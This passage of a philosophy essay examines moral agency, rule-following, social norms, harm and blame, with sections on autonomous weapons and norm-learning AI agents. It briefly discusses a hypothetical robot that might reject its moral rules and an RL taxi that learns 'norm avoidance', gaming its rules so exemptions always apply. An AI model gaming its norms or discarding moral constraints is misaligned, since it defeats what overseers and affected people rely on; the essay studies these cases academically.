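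Some objections overlook this qualification. Madock imagines two nations that agree to fight a war entirely with machines, in a zone without people, and to treat it as settled when one side's machines win. He thinks this war is permissible because nobody dies, and he argues that the right-reasons view must be false because it would forbid the war. But the view gives only a consideration that others can outweigh, which doesn't forbid anything by itself. It's also doubtful that the view applies to this war, since machines that only destroy other machines make no decisions about life and death.

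Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, challenges the comparison with soldiers instead. Real armies contain some people who kill for bad reasons. Young argues that a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Only ideal soldiers would be better than machines in this respect, and machines might still be preferable even to them if they saved more lives. This argument is persuasive if hatred is worse than indifference, but less so to someone who finds the unfeeling soldier just as disturbing as the racist one.

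Dombrovszki compares autonomous weapons with driverless cars, which may also have to make life-and-death decisions. Purves and colleagues answer that cars have a peaceful purpose and would make such decisions only rarely, though they are willing to accept that their argument may count against cars too. Dombrovszki replies that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and by that measure the difference between weapons and cars is small. He also questions whether every soldier needs the right intention, since it may be enough for commanders to have it when they give their orders.

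That suggests we could also resist the argument by looking for the reasons in the people behind the machine, as we do when someone fires a bullet. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle, and Madock suggests that Robillard would hold everyone who makes up the system responsible. This approach works best when those people can foresee what the machine will do. If a commander knows only that it will choose its targets well, her reasons for sending it may be excellent, but they are not reasons for killing the particular person it kills.

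Purves and Jenkins have since developed a different objection with Michael Skerker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they argue that machines can't understand the value of life, and so can't take over the permission that soldiers have to kill one another in war. This objection is less about the machine's motives than about what the victims are entitled to. It resembles Quinn's objection to using people and will persuade roughly the same readers.

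### An agent that can reject its rules

If machines are objectionable because they can't act for moral reasons, an obvious remedy is to build ones that can, but Podschwadek (2017) argues in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* that this would carry its own risk. He imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, at a military base. A drunk, bad-tempered colleague named Frank is blocking a doorway, and MU14 has a taser. Podschwadek describes three levels of belief that bear on what MU14 does next.

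- Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
- Tasering Frank would be morally wrong.
- It is good to accept that moral judgment as a valid guide to action.

A robot that held back only to avoid being switched off would lack the third belief, and Podschwadek wouldn't call it praiseworthy. But MU14 can hold that belief as its own only if it can examine the belief and give it up. It may well find grounds to give it up, because moral rules conflict and leave many situations undecided. A clever machine might notice this, and it could respond by improving the rules, giving more weight to other considerations, or ceasing to care about morality.

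The makers could try to prevent this by making the machine unable to question its moral rules, if that is technically possible. The machine would be safe, but Podschwadek compares its goodness to that of a sharp knife. On his account, the makers can't both guarantee good behaviour and produce an agent that deserves praise for it.

The conclusion may be too strong. Susan Wolf has argued that an agent who can't help doing the right thing may still deserve praise, if the reasons leave her no choice. Someone who finds it unthinkable to walk past a drowning child is no less admirable for that. If Wolf is right, an agent can deserve praise without a real chance of going wrong, as long as she is reliable because she grasps the reasons. Podschwadek's safe machine wouldn't meet this condition, because its reliability would come from a block on reflection.

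Huck is a difficult case for Podschwadek too. He believes that helping Jim is wrong and accepts that belief as valid, so by the three-level test he deserves no praise. But his case also shows the problem with putting rules beyond question. The rules he grew up with required him to return Jim to slavery, and a machine that had learned them and could neither question them nor feel sympathy would have sent the letter.

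## Norms: following a rule and merely fitting it

Huck learned the wrong rules, but he did learn rules, which is harder to explain than it looks. A rule applies to cases that haven't come up yet, so a record of past behaviour can fit more than one rule. Suppose the second shopkeeper has charged everyone the same price for thirty years, and nobody from across the river has ever come in. Her receipts fit the rule "charge everyone the same", but they fit "charge everyone the same, except people from across the river" just as well. If somebody from across the river then comes in and she charges him double, we can't tell from those receipts whether she has broken the first rule or followed the second.

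If nothing else settles it either, it makes no sense to say that she made a mistake, because her conduct would have a pattern, as the tides do, but no standard would make it correct or incorrect.

### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented the argument as it had struck him and did not endorse it. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

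- x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Kripke admits that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as he reinterpreted "plus", and he can do the same to any further instruction she cites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he lets her know everything about her past behaviour and her own mind, so bad memory isn't the problem. If she still can't find the fact that makes her an adder, he concludes that there isn't one. The fact has to pick out addition for every pair of numbers, and on Kripke's account it also has to show why she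 should say 125, not just that she will.

David Lewis accepted the natural reply, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. Nothing about the person doing the sum amounts to an intention to do something different, so she means addition. The shopkeeper's case would then depend on whether the shopkeeper had some grudge against the people across the river. Critics object that Lewis's view makes it hard to see how the person doing the sum knows what she means, since she knows that 125 is the answer that fits without surveying her past sums and inferring that addition is the simplest theory of them.

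### Correction by other people

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person in isolation determines which rule she is following, and looks at how other people respond to her answers. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough and his wrong answers look like ordinary slips. Such judgments are useful in practice, for example when we buy five apples from a grocer. If someone says that 68 + 57 is 5, others correct him, and if he persists, they stop treating him as able to add.

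Some philosophers go further and define a correct answer as one that agrees with the community. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, objects that whole communities make mistakes. On a dark night I may call a horsey-looking cow a horse, and so might 17,000 people just like me. If the community's responses fix what is correct, none of us is wrong, and "horse" means "horse or cow". The definition is worse when applied to ethics. Huck's whole town agreed that helping Jim was theft, and anyone there who called slavery wrong would have been mistaken by definition.

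Robert Brandom keeps the idea that norms depend on people holding one another to account, but he denies that whatever they accept is correct. For Brandom, a practice contains norms when its members treat one another's performances as right or wrong, for example by rewarding or punishing them. He recognizes that the quus problem arises again for punishments, because any finite record of them also fits many rules. He therefore holds that punishments can themselves be appropriate or inappropriate, and that the explanation never reaches a level free of norms.

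Brandom's concession will disappoint people who hoped to learn how norms arise from behaviour that has none. Barry Stroud thought nobody could supply the facts they wanted, which would have to get us into language without our already understanding one. If Brandom is right, a practical consequence is that adding punishments to regular behaviour will not by itself produce a being that follows a norm.

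### What a person would say

Perhaps the missing fact is about her alone after all. She is disposed to answer with the sum, even for questions nobody has asked her, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. On this view, she means addition by "plus" because she would give the sum.

But her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers fits her dispositions perfectly. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, although it would decay long before it got there. In 1989 Boghossian thought that this kind of reply might work, and that Kripke had to show that it couldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Boghossian had turned against it by 2015. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri while remaining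 an ordinary glass, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but we wouldn't call her a potential world champion for that reason.

The main objection to equating following a rule with fitting it is that no one could ever make a mistake. Smith always forgets to carry, so she says that 19 + 19 is 28. If she means whatever function her answers fit, she doesn't mean addition, and 28 is correct. The same would be true of any other answer she was disposed to give.

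The usual repair is to count only what people say in good conditions, such as when they are alert and the light is good. Boghossian argues that nobody can specify those conditions without assuming what the theory was meant to explain. A man may look at a currawong in perfect light and think "magpie" because he believes magpies are the only birds around. To exclude such cases, the theorist has to exclude every background belief that could mislead the man, which requires saying what makes a belief a belief about magpies.

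These difficulties also arise for every person who adds two numbers, and hardly anyone concludes that people can't add. So it would be unfair to deny that a machine follows a rule merely because its past outputs also fit other rules. But people treat their answers as open to correction, and most are bothered when they find they forgot to carry a digit. Hannah Ginsborg suggests that this sense of an appropriate way to go on is more basic than any grasp of rules.

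### What makes a rule a social norm

Many norms, unlike the rules of arithmetic, hold only because people keep them. Setman and Kelly (2020) write that people are inclined from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms around them, including unwritten ones such as how close to stand to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a disagreement over whether norms consist of recurrent behaviour or of people's beliefs and expectations.

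Cristina Bicchieri's influential definition combines the two. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it when two conditions are met.

- Empirical expectation: they believe that enough other people follow the rule.
- Normative expectation: they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish them if they don't.

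In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe the second condition as a second-order belief because it is a belief about what other people think. A review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a sharing rule, which people may follow partly because they expect those who refuse to suffer gossip or get worse treatment in later exchanges. Bicchieri calls a pattern that depends only on the first condition, such as a fashion, a descriptive norm.

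Her definition explains how a norm can change what is sensible to do. Suppose two market traders sell to each other, and each can give full weight or short weight. One of them gets the payoffs below. The last row assumes that cheating an honest partner now lowers that trader's payoff by 2, through guilt or lost reputation.

| Her choice | If she expects honesty | If she expects cheating |
|---|---|---|
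| Full weight | 3 | 0 |
| Short weight, no norm | 4 | 1 |
| Short weight, with the norm | 2 | 1 |

Without the norm, she does better by giving short weight, whatever she expects the other trader to do. With it, she does best to be honest if she expects honesty (3 against 2) and to cheat if she expects cheating (1 against 0). The traders now face a coordination problem, since each wants to match the other. A norm can therefore collapse quickly once people lose confidence in one another, even if nobody's character has changed.

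The definition requires a follower to have beliefs about other people's beliefs, but it places few limits on her motives. Even Kant's shopkeeper may be following a social norm if he fears that customers who disapprove of overcharging will go elsewhere. The definition also makes the duty to return runaways a social norm in Huck's town. The second shopkeeper's fairness is different if she would still charge fairly in a town where everyone cheated and nobody minded. Bicchieri treats moral norms as ones that people prefer to follow more or less unconditionally, whatever others do or expect.

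### Stepping back from one's motives

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, thinks that moral agency also requires the ability to assess one's own motives and decide whether to act on them, which she calls normative self-government. When a hungry cat chases a mouse, its hunger and the sight of the mouse guide what it does. A hungry person who sees a colleague's sandwich is also aware of being tempted, and can ask whether her hunger is a good enough reason to take it. In Korsgaard's view, a moral agent acts on a motive only after endorsing it, or at least with the power to reject it, and other animals lack that power because they don't think about their motives.

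Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that an animal can act from a moral motive without examining it. In Kenya in 2003, observers watched an elephant called Grace try repeatedly to lift Eleanor, a dying matriarch from another family. On Rowlands's view, Grace's motive was moral if she was responding to Eleanor's distress as something bad, even if she could not ask herself whether the motive was a good one. He calls such an animal a moral subject but accepts that nobody should hold it responsible.

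Korsgaard's side can answer that an unexamined impulse merely happens to the animal, so the animal doesn't govern itself. Rowlands asks why, if a person's first impulse merely happens to her, her verdict on that impulse doesn't merely happen to her as well. A second verdict on the first would raise the same question. This is a strong reply to the claim that reflection puts us in control, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that reflection lets us correct our norms. Huck's sympathy saved Jim, but because Huck never used it to question the rule he had learned, he went on thinking that only a bad boy would have done what he did.

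Kristin Andrews proposes a less demanding starting point called naïve normativity. A creature needs a sense of "how we do things around here" and must be able to recognise its own group and learn from it. It needn't be able to state a rule or think about anyone's beliefs. Toddlers who protest when a visitor plays a familiar game the wrong way seem to have this sense long before they could meet Korsgaard's or Bicchieri's requirements.

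### Monkeys and corn, monkeys and grapes

Some monkeys may have part of the ability to follow norms. Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten (2013) gave groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa a tray of corn dyed pink and a tray dyed blue, and made one colour taste bitter. The bitter colour was pink for some groups and blue for others, and each group learned to avoid it. Months later the team offered both colours without the bitter taste. Of 27 infants who had never encountered the bitter corn, 26 ate the colour their mothers ate. When males moved to a group with the opposite preference, nearly all of them switched to the local colour, although they had learned from experience that it tasted bad.

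The newcomers may be deferring to how things are done, or they may assume that the locals know which food is safe, as a tourist does when choosing a busy restaurant. To show that the monkeys follow a norm, we would want to see them object when one ate the other colour, but the experiment did not test for that.

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported something like an objection in capuchin monkeys, which they had taught to exchange a token for food. A monkey would usually accept a slice of cucumber if her neighbour got cucumber too. If the neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, she often refused to trade or rejected the cucumber. Many people took this as a protest against unfair treatment. Critics answered that seeing a grape makes cucumber disappointing, whoever gets the grape, and later experiments had mixed results. In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues reanalysed data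 from 18 species and found no evidence that animals in such experiments reject food because others get more.

Even a genuine protest might show only that the monkey resents losing out. A norm of fairness also applies when someone else loses out. Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees would punish theft from others by letting them pull stolen food out of the thief's reach. Dominant chimpanzees did so when the food had been theirs, but not when it had been stolen from another chimpanzee, even a relative. This is evidence against third-party punishment in captive chimpanzees, though they might enforce norms in some other way. The current evidence that animals conform to their group is much stronger than the evidence that they hold one another to a standard.

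### Moral and conventional rules

Young children already distinguish moral norms from conventional ones. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked them whether hitting another child, or a breach of etiquette such as wearing pyjamas to school, would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school. From about the age of four, and by some measures earlier, children tend to say that permission makes the pyjamas acceptable but not the hitting. They cite the rule to explain why wearing pyjamas is wrong, and say that hitting is wrong because it hurts. Turiel concluded that people treat moral rules as serious, general and independent of authority, and conventional rules as local and open to change.

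The features don't always go together. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and others (2007) asked adults about harmful acts outside the playground, such as whipping a drunken sailor. Many participants thought whipping was acceptable in a period when it was lawful and common, so their judgments of harm depended on authority and custom. Still, a being that saw no difference between wearing pyjamas and hitting someone would seem to have missed something about hitting.

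James Blair thought that psychopaths might be such beings. In 1995 he put Turiel's questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. Unlike the other patients, the psychopaths did not draw the usual distinction. They were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. They said that even the conventional offences would be wrong with permission, whereas Blair had predicted they would say that hitting would be fine with permission. He suggested that men who hoped for release were trying to show how much they now respected rules.

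Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) redesigned the test so that prisoners could no longer look good by calling every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that most people would consider half the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify those acts. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

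The two results conflict only if both tests measure the same thing. Blair asked what his patients thought, and they had a motive to mislead him. Aharoni and his colleagues asked what most people think, which someone can answer correctly without sharing those views. Psychopaths may therefore be able to recognise moral rules despite Blair's result, and Aharoni's result does not show that they accept any. If they do know the difference between moral and conventional rules but don't care, knowing norms is not enough to make someone follow them. But it may be enough for blame, since theories of reasons-responsiveness require a stronger ability to recognise reasons than to act on them.

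### Norms in artificial agents

Programs can also learn to keep and enforce rules. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train groups of agents in a simple video game where they gathered berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so agents had difficulty learning to avoid it. In some versions a rule forbade eating it. Any agent that broke the rule got a visible mark, and the others earned a reward for zapping a marked agent and lost points for zapping an unmarked one.

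The researchers then added a pointless taboo on a harmless berry. With this extra taboo, the agents learned to enforce and obey the useful rule sooner, because they had more offenders to practise punishing. This suggests one possible reason why human societies have so many silly rules. But the agents only responded to rewards and zaps, and the program had fixed in advance which berries were taboo and how much reward enforcement earned.

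Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired copies of a language model and asked each to pick a name from a list, with points if the two choices matched. They did not specify which name to pick. Each copy had a record of its own recent rounds but no information about the rest of the group. Groups still settled on one name, and a committed minority could later get a group to switch to another. In Bicchieri's terms, this resembles a descriptive norm at most, since a copy that picked an unusual name lost points but gave the others no reason to condemn it.

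Most engineers who want ethical behaviour from a learning agent state the standard themselves. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed papers published up to January 2024 and found that a majority changed the reward or the policy. The test environments included a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical, and a game in which agents should put rubbish in a bin rather than throw it at one another. Some papers on learning human norms seemed to the reviewers to be about preferences, such as one on a robot chef that learns its owner's tastes.

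Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, keeps the norms explicit and separate from the reward. His example is a self-driving taxi under a rule against stopping on the road. During training, a component called the judge checks each result of the taxi's actions against the rule, using arguments supplied on behalf of the taxi company and the police. One such result might be that the taxi has stopped on a city street beside a nearly empty car park.

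- The rule applies, because the taxi is on the road.
- The company's argument defeats the rule, because taxis may stop briefly for passengers.
- The police's argument defeats the company's, because there is parking nearby.

Nothing defeats the police's argument, so the rule applies and the judge sends the taxi a violation signal of −1. If there were no car park and the road were ordinary, the exception for taxis would apply and the signal would be 0.

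The taxi estimates its future violations and its future reward separately. It first finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one among them with the highest expected reward. Suppose one action leads to no violations and a reward of 4, another to no violations and a reward of 6, and a third to one violation and a reward of 500. The taxi chooses the second. Norms therefore have strict priority over reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward generally can't express such a priority, and Alcaraz advises against replacing it with a penalty on the reward.

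Alcaraz's taxi comes closer to following a rule than the berry-gatherers do, because no profit can offset its fine. But it still seems to respond to a signal rather than to the rule. The judge, which can cite the car park as the ground for its verdict, doesn't control the taxi. After training, the engineers can remove the stakeholders' arguments, and the taxi will still avoid the stops that were judged violations. If they retrained it without the signal, it would learn to stop wherever stopping was profitable. Learning through penalties doesn't disqualify the taxi, since people also learn many norms through punishment. But a driver who has accepted the rule can recognise an illegal stop as a mistake even when nobody penalises it, and nothing in the taxi's training gives it a way to do that.

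Alcaraz also investigates what he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. A taxi might, for instance, choose streets without car parks so that its exemption always holds. It would commit no violations, but the police would still have traffic stopping on the road. Human drivers also game rules, usually because they understand them very well. The taxi's grasp is more limited. A human driver in a strange town can learn a new rule by reading a sign, but nobody can give the taxi a new norm after training, because it couldn't work out what the norm required. An operator can only tell it whether a familiar norm is on or off, and only if its training included that signal.

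## Counterfactuals: what would have happened otherwise

A driver knocks down a cyclist and says that he swerved in front of her, so nobody could have stopped in time. If that is true, most people will excuse her, even though the cyclist's injury is the same. Her excuse is the counterfactual that she would have hit him even if she had been driving more slowly or paying closer attention.

People use counterfactuals to judge harm and blame. They also use them to decide whether an agent acted freely, to tell a true friend from someone who is friendly only while it suits them, and to criticise an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. A person can be free, or a true friend, without reasoning about counterfactuals, but someone who wants to avoid harming people has to reason about them. So does a machine if we require it to avoid harm.

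### Harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from the comparative account of harm, which is the most widely accepted. Under this account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. An assault therefore harms its victim, but a painful operation that saves a patient's life doesn't harm the patient.

The counterfactual account of harm has a problem when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob loses his clubs whatever Alice does, so on this account she apparently hasn't harmed him. If that defence worked for Alice, it would work for any thief whose victim would otherwise have lost the same property to someone else. Philosophers call this problem preemption.

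The account can also imply harm where there is none. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a definition that handles both cases. Under this definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold.

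- She ends up below a default level of well-being, which is roughly what she was entitled to expect.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether an act caused an outcome, we can imagine the act away and keep other facts as they actually were. Eve did not steal Bob's clubs. If we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob still has them, so Alice caused the loss. Batman's decision also caused Robin to go without clubs, but Robin was not entitled to expect any. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, before every season, Robin would have a complaint.

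On this definition, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, whose income depends on tips, but not a European waiter who expects none. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. It also means the causal facts alone can't establish whether an act was harmful, because the default comes from norms about what people may expect of one another.

Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default level of well-being. In Alice's case, they compare the theft with not stealing and leave out the theft's effect on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object with the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction in the patient. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm, because he followed them. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who asks whether the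 drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no treatment, and on that comparison it did.

They offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer swims out to help, and the second will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. The rival definition lets us hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, in which case a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer therefore counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. Allowing facts to be held fixed gives the right answer about Alice but a doubtful one about the officer, and someone still has to judge which facts to hold fixed.

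The choice of alternatives matters as well. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. They count this as harm, but not as what they call strict harm, because doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved round the obstacle. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away. If alerting Bob counts as an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition helps identify what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it can't settle which of them is right.

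### Degrees of blame

Harm is often uncertain when an agent acts, and preventing it may be costly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition of intention uses the same kind of causal model, combine these two considerations in a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. For one bad outcome and one alternative act, it is:

(probability of the outcome given the act − its probability given the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

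If the difference in probability is negative, it counts as 0. If the alternative has a lower cost, the extra cost also counts as 0. N is any number larger than the costs involved, and a larger N means that the extra cost reduces the blame by less. When there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blame is the highest value calculated for any of them.

In one of their cases, an agent stands beside a lever. If he does nothing, six people will die. If he pulls it, five of them will die anyway, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. He does nothing. His blame for each of the five deaths is 1 − 1 = 0, because he could not have prevented them. For the sixth it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, provided that pulling the lever requires no sacrifice from him.

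Suppose N is 10 and pulling the lever would break his wrist, at a cost of 3. His blame for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × (10 − 3)/10 = 0.56. If pulling it would kill him, at a cost of 9.9, his blame falls to 0.008. This matches the common view that we may admire people who die to save a stranger but shouldn't blame those who don't.

The formula covers one outcome at a time. Someone who diverts a trolley from five people to one has a degree of 1 for the single death, even if she did the right thing. The degree measures how far that death depended on her choice and how great a burden it would have been for her to prevent it, not whether she acted wrongly.

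The judgment also depends on whose probabilities we use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not know about a side effect because he never read the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let us use the probabilities that these people ought to have had. They measure praise against what people would normally do, so Bob deserves no credit for Tom's survival just because he could have shot Tom this morning and didn't. They also give no praise for good outcomes that the agent didn't intend.

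Preemption is a problem here too. Suppose Alice knows that Eve will certainly take Bob's clubs if Alice doesn't. Alice's theft then makes no difference to whether Bob loses them, so her blame for his loss is 0 even though she took them.

### Blame without alternatives

Harry Frankfurt used a case with the same structure in 1969 to attack the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, say a murder, but would prefer not to get involved. He watches Jones. If Jones were about to decide against the murder, Black would take control of his brain and make him commit it. Jones decides on the murder for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided killing his victim, but he seems just as guilty as he would have been if Black had not been there.

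Some defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have started to decide the other way, which would have made Black step in. John Martin Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it too slight to explain why Jones is responsible, since the alternative would have been a murder committed under Black's control, not a free decision to spare the victim. The reply is better if we blame Jones specifically for killing the man on his own initiative, because he could have avoided that.

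Robert Kane, David Widerker and others ask how Black knows when to step in. He must rely on some earlier sign, such as a blush. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, his decision was already settled, and those who think that freedom requires an open future will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide either way after it appears. Derk Pereboom tried to avoid this dilemma with the example of a man who is thinking of cheating on his taxes. The man can decide against it only if he first attends seriously to the moral reasons, and a device in his brain would make him cheat the moment he did. Attending to them wouldn't settle his decision, so nothing guarantees it in advance. He cheats without ever attending to them. Critics reply that he could at least have attended to them.

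Kadri Vihvelin argues instead that Jones keeps his ability to do otherwise because Black never intervenes. Suppose a sorcerer stands ready to turn a glass into steel if anyone drops it. The glass won't break, but until he casts his spell it is as fragile as any other. In the same sense, Jones may be able to decide against the murder even though Black would not let him use that ability. This account of abilities is plausible, but it gives up the idea that a responsible agent must have had a real chance of a different result.

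Frankfurt himself thought that circumstances excuse a person only if they explain why he acted. In another of his examples, a man has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He then does it because of his earlier decision, uninfluenced by the threat. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would reduce his blame because the penalty for refusing was so severe. But he never took the penalty into account, so it seems strange that it should excuse him.

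Fischer and Ravizza drew a similar lesson when they tied responsibility to the process that actually produced an act. Whether that process responds to reasons still depends on counterfactuals, but these are about what it would produce if Black were absent and the reasons were different. Frankfurt's case therefore counts against one counterfactual test of responsibility but not against others.

### What a friend would do

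In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit argued that some of the most important things people give one another consist partly in what they would do if circumstances were different. Someone who helps you move house does you a favour, but to be your friend he must also be disposed to help if you become unpopular or if helping becomes a nuisance. An acquaintance who finds you useful can do you exactly the same favours as a friend without giving you friendship.

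Respect also depends on counterfactuals. Pettit often uses the example of Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Torvald dotes on Nora and lets her do almost anything she likes, but under the law and customs of the time he could stop her whenever he wanted. In Pettit's view she isn't free, even if he never interferes, because her choices depend on his staying in a good mood. Respect requires that he would leave her alone even if his wishes or hers changed.

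Pettit's argument applies to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a fair price only as long as honesty is profitable. If Pettit is right, the child in his shop receives less than the child in the honest shop across the street, even though her change will always be correct. The shopkeeper's readiness to cheat is part of how he treats her now, as well as a reason to predict that he would cheat at a resort where customers never return. A list of what actually happens would omit this readiness, just as it would omit whether a robot had kept a way back open.

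Pettit restricts the demand to a range of relevant changes, which depends on the relationship. If every imaginable change counted, we would have to conclude, implausibly, that friendship hardly exists, because few friendships would survive one friend's becoming a murderer.

A case modelled on Frankfurt's suggests a deeper difficulty. Suppose a hypnotist would turn your friend against you if you ever lost your job, but you keep it and the hypnotist never acts. Your friend would not have stood by you if you had lost it, yet he seems to be a true friend. The friendship seems to depend on his actual attachment to you, and the counterfactuals are normally good evidence of that attachment. Pettit could accept this and say that the friendship consists in a disposition, which the hypnotist would destroy. The first shopkeeper would still fall short, because no hypnotist is needed to make him overcharge.

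### What if everyone did that?

Parents often ask a child who picks a flower in a park, "What if everyone did that?" One flower makes no difference, and the child may reasonably reply that not everyone will pick one. The question is about a world that nobody expects. Kant made it central to ethics by requiring people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone in need did so, nobody would believe such promises.

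Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary people reason in this way. They used stories in which an act is harmless when a few people do it but disastrous when many do. In one, a man who fishes in a lake wants to use a new, more powerful hook, and the researchers varied how many other people would like to use it too. His own use does no harm in either version, but people found it less acceptable when many others were interested.

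The researchers explain this with a model in which people judge an act by how good or bad the result would be if everyone interested in doing it did so. Suppose the lake can support seven of the new hooks. If three people want to use one, they all can and the fish survive. If fifteen want to, the fish disappear, so using the hook seems wrong even if only one person would actually do it. When the researchers varied the numbers, adults' judgments followed the model's predictions. Models based only on the act's actual outcome or on a fixed rule did not explain the pattern. Children's judgments were similar to adults'.

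Counting only the people who are interested in doing something solves an old puzzle about universalization. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but it isn't wrong to become a dentist. Few people want to, so the imagined world in which all of them do is much like ours. This approach works less well for lying, because a liar can't excuse himself by pointing out that nobody else in the village wants to lie.

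Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss a fishing case, in which a group of fishermen overfish until the stock collapses. Each has good reason to believe that the others will overfish whatever he does, so his own restraint would almost certainly make no difference. His degree of blame is then close to 0, and the blame of all the fishermen may add up to much less than 1. If we treat the group as a single agent, its degree of blame is close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among the members. An ordinary counterfactual changes only one fisherman's choice, so it leaves out what they could have done together. Universalization avoids this problem because each fisherman considers what would happen if they all made the same choice.

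Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) put language models in a similar position, in simulated communities that shared resources such as a lake. Most groups used up what they shared, and even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did much better when the models' instructions stated what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount. The models could evidently use the result of universalizing, but the researchers had worked it out for them.

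### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Suppose half of the people with a disease survive without treatment. Drug A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Its survival rate is 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%. Drug B saves 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. A doctor who looks only at how many patients live has no reason to prefer one drug over the other.

Richens and colleagues, who devised the example, think doctors would choose drug A. The table shows what happens to 100 patients on each drug if the risk of dying from drug B is independent of whether the patient would have survived the disease.

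| What happens to the patient | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived anyway | 50 | 40 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Dies, and would have died anyway | 20 | 10 |

For every 100 patients, drug B saves ten more than drug A but kills ten who would have lived untreated. A clinical trial can't show this, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. The trial shows only that half survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug. Unless we assume that a patient's survival on drug B is independent of whether they would survive untreated, the drug might kill anywhere between 0 and 20 patients who would have lived. Finding the true number requires knowing how the drug works, as well as how often it works.

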